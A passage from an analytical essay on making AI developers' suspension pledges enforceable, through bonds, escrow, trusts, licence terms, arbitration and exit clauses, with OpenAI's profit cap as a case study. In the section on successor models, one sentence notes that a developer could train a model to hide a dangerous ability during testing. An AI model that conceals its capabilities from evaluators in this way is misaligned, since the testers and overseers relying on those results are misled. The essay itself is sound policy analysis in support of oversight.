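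Using chips as collateral also addresses part of the power-shift problem. If AI becomes more valuable, so does the computing power needed to run it. A state that kept 40% of its chips abroad would lose that share of its computing capacity if it broke the pledge, whatever the chips were worth in dollars. It could reduce the loss by adding chips at home, so the agreement would have to set a minimum share to keep abroad and let inspectors count the chips in both places.

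The host might invent a breach in order to keep the chips. In Williamson's account, the best hostage is one that the giver values and the holder does not, but almost any government would like a large supply of AI chips. Chip licences could make seized chips useless to the host, although whoever issued the licences would then have power over both countries. The depositor would also risk spying, because its models and data would be in buildings that the host controlled.

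Two rival states could each host the other's chips as security, but this would have the same weakness as forfeits that companies pay each other. If both states broke their suspension pledges, each could seize the other's chips and end up roughly even. Destroying the chips instead would leave both sides with a loss. A third country could also hold them, if it was strong enough to resist pressure from either state.

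### Two deposits of Iranian money

States have used escrow to settle disputes, and two agreements between the United States and Iran show how it can work and fail. In the first, the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, Iran agreed to free 52 American hostages in exchange for the release of assets that the United States had frozen. The United States moved nearly $8 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. On 20 January, Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, which allowed the release of the money.

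That exchange was quick because an outsider could check one simple event. The accords also had to secure payments that might continue for years. They created a tribunal in The Hague to decide claims between the two countries and their citizens, and a security account to pay Americans who won claims against Iran. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the account. Part of the money Iran recovered went into the account until the balance reached $1 billion, and Iran promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million.

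Iran's security account paid more than $2 billion to American claimants, and Iran could not block an award by refusing to pay. But Iran stopped topping up the account after the balance fell below $500 million in late 1992. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its obligation and said it expected Iran to comply, but the United States soon complained to the tribunal that it had not. The money already deposited was reliable security, but an AI pledge whose deposit had to grow with a company or an economy would depend on a promise to add more, like the one Iran broke.

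Iran's position was also unusual because the United States had frozen the money before the deal. A state that placed assets it could otherwise use in escrow would give up much more.

The 2023 agreement involved about $6 billion that South Korea owed Iran for oil and that American sanctions had frozen in Korean banks. In September the money moved to restricted accounts in Qatar, where Iran could use it only for humanitarian goods such as food and medicine, under American oversight. The United States and Iran each released five prisoners. On 7 October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and within a week American officials said they had reached an understanding with Qatar that Iran would not receive the money for the time being.

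Iran had released the prisoners, and the attack was not a breach of the exchange. But Qatar depends on the United States for its defence, and its banks need access to the dollar, so it had good reasons to cooperate with Washington. The Algerian certificate had settled the main release in a day, whereas the Qatari arrangement let the United States block any money Iran had not yet spent.

A state asked to make a deposit for an AI pledge would have to consider the risk of losing it despite keeping the pledge. Like the false alarms that increase the size of a company's bond, this risk increases the deposit needed to deter a breach. If the state expected to lose the deposit with probability 0.6 after a breach and 0.3 even when it kept its word, the deposit would have to be twice as large as with a holder that always returned it when due.

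## How a developer can get round a device without breaking it

A developer can avoid the halt while leaving its bond, trigger holder and indicators as the contract set them up. It can persuade the other parties to cancel, move its customers to a model the pledge does not cover, pass the halted model to someone the pledge does not bind, or keep the dispute in court until the 90 days are over.

### Cancelling by agreement

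Suppose the invented developer made its pledge to one large customer, a hospital group, which would receive the forfeit after a breach. When the trigger event occurs, the group values the protection from a halt at $100 million but would lose $40 million by working without the model. It should therefore accept any payment above $60 million to cancel the pledge, and the developer would pay up to $5.4 billion. The two sides sign a cancellation, so the developer never commits a breach, although most of the danger falls on the public, who have no say in the deal.

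Anyone who expected this would have given the pledge little weight from the start. Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) analyses a similar case, in which a firm signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering its market. Once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers may both do better by rewriting the contract. If they know the same facts and cannot bind themselves against rewriting, the contract does not deter entry. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts such contracts with capital investment, which a firm cannot undo by signing another document.

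The argument has several premises, and a designer can try to make each of them false.

The developer can cancel the pledge by agreement only if everyone whose consent is needed gains from cancelling. It could make this harder by adding more beneficiaries, each with a veto. If each would independently sell its consent with a probability of 90%, ten would all sell 35% of the time and fifty only 0.5% of the time. But $5.4 billion divided among fifty is $108 million each, so the developer can afford to raise the odds that each one sells. One beneficiary that the contract forbids from taking the developer's money would probably protect the pledge better than fifty that can take it.

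The argument also assumes that both sides know the same facts. Dewatripont found that private information could restore some of the contract's force, and *Commitment without Reputation* reaches different results depending on whether others can observe the contract. In the hospital's case, managers might refuse a deal because they suspect the developer of hiding how serious the flaw is. That suspicion blocks a deal only when the deal offers little gain. If the group demanded $1 billion to cover the worst outcome it feared, the developer would still be $4.4 billion ahead.

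Finally, the developer and the other parties can agree to change the terms, which the law usually allows. In 1919 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote that a clause forbidding a change "may be changed like any other". Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, noted that courts still seemed reluctant to enforce such clauses. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that this reluctance can hurt the parties, because both may gain from being held to the original terms even if both later want to alter them. A developer making a pledge is in that position, since customers and legislators will give it less credit for a pledge it can cancel.

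### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI promised the public a share of its success and later removed the promise with the agreement of nearly everyone whose agreement counted. OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit arm under its nonprofit and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own any returns above that. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, expected lower caps in later rounds, and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

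The profit cap may have been due to loosen anyway. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that ordinary stock would replace the capped structure. He said the caps made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025).

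Each party had a reason to agree to OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of them from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's board chair valued the nonprofit's new shareholding at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

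Two state attorneys general represented the public in OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her review took just over a year, and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for it. California's review took about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

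The attorneys general substantially changed OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the final plan, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it, although the wording does not clearly cover withdrawing a model already on sale.

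None of the published conditions kept the cap. Delaware's attorney general wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly in financial terms, and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) relied on the same kind of fairness. The officials were therefore protecting the value of the nonprofit's claim, so the parties could exchange the claim itself for something else.

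*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, describes that exchange. The nonprofit had held about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps. It now holds 26% and a warrant that will give it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition couldn't tell whether the nonprofit was worse off, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the caps or the size of the warrant.

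The guardian of a suspension pledge needs narrower instructions than an official responsible for a charity's finances. If a developer offered a health charity $1 billion to cancel the developer's halt, such an official might reasonably accept, but a guardian who may consider only whether the danger has passed would have to refuse.

The guardian should not own part of the developer either, because it would then lose money if development halted, as would a cloud host with shares in the developer. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about the warrant, which gives OpenAI's nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

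A second board's consent also means little if the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigners' review of the first year under the California memorandum, reports that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. The second of them joined about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline.

### Guardians the parties cannot dismiss

One remedy for renegotiation is an irrevocable trust. The developer transfers the bond to a trustee, who follows written instructions on when to pay it out and when to return it. Neither the developer nor its customers can change those instructions alone. The trustee should also hold the developer's right to amend the pledge, because otherwise the parties could cancel the promised halt and the bond would never be forfeited.

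American courts can still end many private trusts if the person who created the trust and all its beneficiaries agree. A charitable trust is harder to undo, because the attorney general can defend it and a court will normally change its purpose only if that purpose has become impossible, impractical, unlawful or wasteful. But a trust that returns $9 billion to a company for good behaviour may not qualify as charitable. A rigid trust also has a drawback for the developer, because drafting errors will be as hard to change as sound terms.

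A second remedy gives outsiders the right to enforce the pledge. Under American contract law, the parties can usually change a promise made for an outsider's benefit until the outsider relies on it, sues or accepts it at a party's request. English law has a similar rule. The developer could therefore ask named hospitals, insurers or public bodies to accept the pledge in writing on the day it signs.

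Outsiders may still be too slow. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in March 2024, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed the case, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. After 26 months, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had done wrong, and Musk planned to appeal.

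Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called his lawsuit against OpenAI an attempt to sabotage a rival. A pledge that lets anyone sue also lets competitors sue. Limiting the right to sue to a published list of plaintiffs would reduce this problem, but the developer would then know exactly whom it has to win over.

A public official can sue without having a personal stake. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The allegations are untested. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

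Bonta's office filed about four months after the attack, when a 90-day halt would already have ended, and said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Outsiders can do more if they learn of a proposed cancellation before it takes effect. If every change to the pledge needs 120 days' public notice, an agreement signed on the day of the trigger event cannot shorten a 90-day halt, and the trustee can refuse any attempt to shorten the notice period.

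### A successor that does the same work

OpenAI's profit caps did not apply to its new company, because they belonged to the old structure and the new one issued ordinary stock. A developer can get round a pledge to suspend one model in a similar way, by releasing another. Suppose the invented developer halts its model on time and releases a new one five days later. If the new model recovers 80% of the lost earnings, the remaining 85 days cost the developer about $1 billion instead of $5.1 billion.

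The sample clause covers the model's weights, every copy of them, including renamed copies, and every model made by altering them. It does not cover a model that the developer trains from scratch with the same methods and data, even though that model may well have the same dangerous ability.

The pledge can instead define the halted system by function. If the trigger event is a finding that the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the halt should cover all the developer's models with that ability. The developer could then release a repaired model during the 90 days, which is good if the Tester has confirmed the repair. A definition based on what customers use the model for would be worse, because it would keep a safe replacement off the market.

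To make the pledge enforceable, the contract can presume that any new model is covered until the Tester clears it. If testing takes 14 days and the new model would earn $60 million a day, waiting costs the developer $840 million in lost earnings. The developer can avoid much of that loss by submitting the model for testing before it is ready for sale.

Testing one model at a time may miss dangerous combinations. A developer could link three weaker models to a search tool and a laboratory database, and the combination might give help that none of the models gives alone. The Tester should therefore test whatever the customer will use, with its tools attached. That means more tests, and a developer can assemble new combinations faster than a testing laboratory can examine them.

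A functional definition also relies on a test, and the developer could train the successor to hide the ability during testing. A broader ban on all new releases during a halt would be easier to check and harder to evade. But it would also hold back safer models and stop sales unrelated to the danger, so developers would be less likely to accept it.

### Moving the model to someone else

A halt on one company does not stop another company that has its own rights to the model. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Fortune reports that Microsoft also keeps rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify AGI, whichever comes first. A suspension pledge by OpenAI alone would not cancel those rights.

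The developer might profit from the transfer. If all the hypothetical developer's customers moved to a licensed partner for the 90 days, and the partner paid the developer 20% of the $120 million of daily revenue, the developer would receive $2.16 billion. Its own costs would probably be low, since the partner would run the servers.

The pledge should therefore require every licence the developer grants to oblige the partner to halt too. Partners will pay less for a licence that someone else can interrupt. Licences signed before the pledge are harder to deal with, because the developer would have to buy back rights it has sold.

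Selling the company may defeat the pledge, depending on the form of the sale. If a buyer purchases the developer's shares, the same company still owes the halt under new ownership. After a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the contracts. If the buyer purchases only the weights and the customer list, it generally does not take on the seller's promises unless it agrees to, so the pledge would bind only the seller, which no longer has a model to suspend. Courts make exceptions for fraud and for sales that merely continue the old business under a new name.

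The pledge can forbid any sale of the weights unless the buyer signs the pledge and posts its own bond. In case the developer sells them anyway, it can give the trustee a publicly registered security interest in the weights beforehand. In American law this interest usually survives an unauthorised sale, as a mortgage survives the sale of a house. However, it may not bind customers who take ordinary licences. It also secures only what the developer owes, so if a court found the forfeit to be a penalty and reduced it, the security would shrink too.

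Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the nonprofit must approve any sale of the company's material assets. It must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to moving either headquarters out of the state. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The state may hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit pays their reasonable costs.

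Under the same document, the right to approve sales lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The promise to keep the headquarters in California is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The attorney general receives 21 days' notice of a move but has no stated power to veto it, so the state would have to persuade OpenAI or find grounds to sue in that time.

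A developer could copy a model's weights to a foreign subsidiary's servers within days, faster than it could move its headquarters, and the subsidiary might argue that it never signed the pledge. The pledge should therefore cover all companies under common control, and the bond should be held in a country where the developer has little influence. Arbitration makes the pledge easier to enforce abroad, because the more than 170 countries that have joined the 1958 New York Convention generally enforce awards made in one another's territory.

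#### Default in other contracts

Lenders often include a cross-default clause, under which a breach of one contract counts as a breach of another. The hypothetical developer could agree that breaking the pledge in any way, including by moving the halted model to an outsider, would put it in default on its loans and cloud contracts. It would then lose its financing if it abandoned the pledge.

The effect depends on the developer's finances. If it had to refinance $10 billion of debt at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher, it would pay an extra $200 million a year, which it earns from the model in under four days. A developer short of cash might go bankrupt over a disputed 24-hour lapse. Giving it time to correct an accidental breach reduces that risk.

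Lenders can waive a default, and they usually want a borrower to keep earning. A bank that expected full repayment if the model kept running, and losses if it was halted, would probably waive the default. The pledge should therefore require the trustee's consent to any waiver, though lenders may accept this only in return for a higher interest rate.

### Waiting for a judge

The developer can also ask a court to stop the trigger holder, the bank or the cloud host from acting while the parties argue. A US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Running the model for those 28 days would bring the developer $1.68 billion.

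To get a longer court order, the developer must show that it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Lost sales alone usually do not qualify, but the permanent loss of customers might. A court refused at this stage to make Amazon restore service to Parler, and a judge would probably be reluctant to restart a model that a named laboratory had reported as dangerous. But the developer needs to succeed only once, and it may have a choice of courts.

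The sample clause removes most of the reward for delay. Its 90 days begin only when the halt is complete, so a 60-day court order only postpones the $5.4 billion cost. At a 12% return, that delay is worth about $107 million. But the public still faces the danger during the delay, and an ageing model may be cheaper to halt later. If the model's earnings had fallen by a third, waiting would save the developer $1.8 billion.

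The developer can also agree in advance to deposit the daily forfeit of $100 million for each day a court order delays the halt, and to lose the deposit if an arbitrator later finds that the trigger event occurred. This would make a weak lawsuit expensive. A developer that had an honest case and lost would also lose the money, so a court might treat the deposit as a penalty.

Arbitration with short deadlines is the usual remedy for slow courts. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. That wait would be worth $900 million to the developer if the model kept running. British construction law comes closer to what a pledge needs. Either party to a building contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must obey the decision until a court or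 arbitrator makes a final ruling.

The five-day review by an arbitrator, with the model switched off meanwhile, applies the same principle to a pledge. The arbitrator would make mistakes more often, because they can't hear much scientific evidence in five days. The parties would also have to pay specialists to be available throughout the year.

Arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, so a hospital that lost access could sue the cloud host. A developer that wanted the halt to fail might quietly encourage the lawsuit. Customers' contracts should say that a suspension under the pledge is not a breach. Shareholders and government agencies could still go to court, and a bankruptcy filing would trigger the automatic stay.

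Expiring permissions are harder to get round in court than notices. When a trigger holder has to send a notice, a judge can preserve the existing situation by telling it to wait. When a permission runs out, the judge has to order the holder to sign a new one, and American courts are generally more reluctant to order someone to act than to hold off.

### When a developer should be able to leave

A pledge can also require a halt that is a mistake. The test may measure the wrong skill, engineers may repair the fault in a week, or hospitals may lose more from the halt than the public gains. Altman's reason for dropping the profit cap was that the industry had changed, which served the company's interest but was not absurd. If one developer halts while many rivals continue, the total danger may fall very little.

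*Designing Contract Modification* gives a further argument for flexibility. Changes are the norm in long-term commercial contracts, and parties who expect their bargaining power to improve may sign earlier if they know they can renegotiate. An AI developer that expects to grow quickly is such a party. But outsiders want it bound because its power is growing, so a right to reopen the terms whenever it became stronger would defeat the purpose of the pledge.

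An exit can make a developer much more willing to sign. Suppose that half of all trigger events involve a fault that engineers can repair in ten days, and that a panel needs another ten to confirm the repair. Without an exit, every halt costs $5.4 billion. With one, the halts for repairable faults last 20 days and cost $1.2 billion each. At a 5% yearly chance of a trigger event, the expected cost of the pledge falls from $270 million a year to $165 million.

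| Way out | If the pledge proves mistaken | How the developer could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The halt runs its full length | It may refuse to sign, or look for a successor model or a friendly buyer |
| Agreement of the signatories | The halt can end in a day | Pay them |
| A fee | The halt ends on payment | Pay whenever the fee is smaller than the remaining earnings |
| Twelve months' notice | Later halts never happen, but a current one continues | Give notice early, before the danger is public |
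| An independent panel's finding | The halt ends once the panel is satisfied | Mislead the panel or influence its members |

A developer that foresees a trigger event can withdraw from the pledge before it happens, unless the required notice period is longer than the advance warning it has. Suppose the managers can tell six months ahead that their next model will probably fail the biology test. With three months' notice they can withdraw before the test takes place, but with twelve they are still bound when the result arrives. Any trigger event during the notice period should require the full 90-day halt, even if the notice period ends before the halt does.

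A party can also use up a notice period in advance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it explains the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be out the next day. Other states disputed this, but they could not make it stay. A pledge should require a developer that suspends or withdraws its notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

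Publicity restrains developers somewhat, but Anthropic removed its pausing commitment without needing any outsider's consent, and published its reasons for doing so. The California memorandum goes further, because it can end only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing. A later attorney general might agree more readily, particularly if OpenAI had become more important to the state's budget.

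The best combination is probably a long public notice period for leaving the pledge and an independent panel that can end a particular halt early. The panel should end a halt only if the developer proves that the danger has gone, and it should not consider the company's losses. The panel will sometimes be wrong. If it released one in twenty dangerous models, the pledge would be slightly weaker, but developers may refuse to sign a pledge with no exit, and then it would protect nobody.
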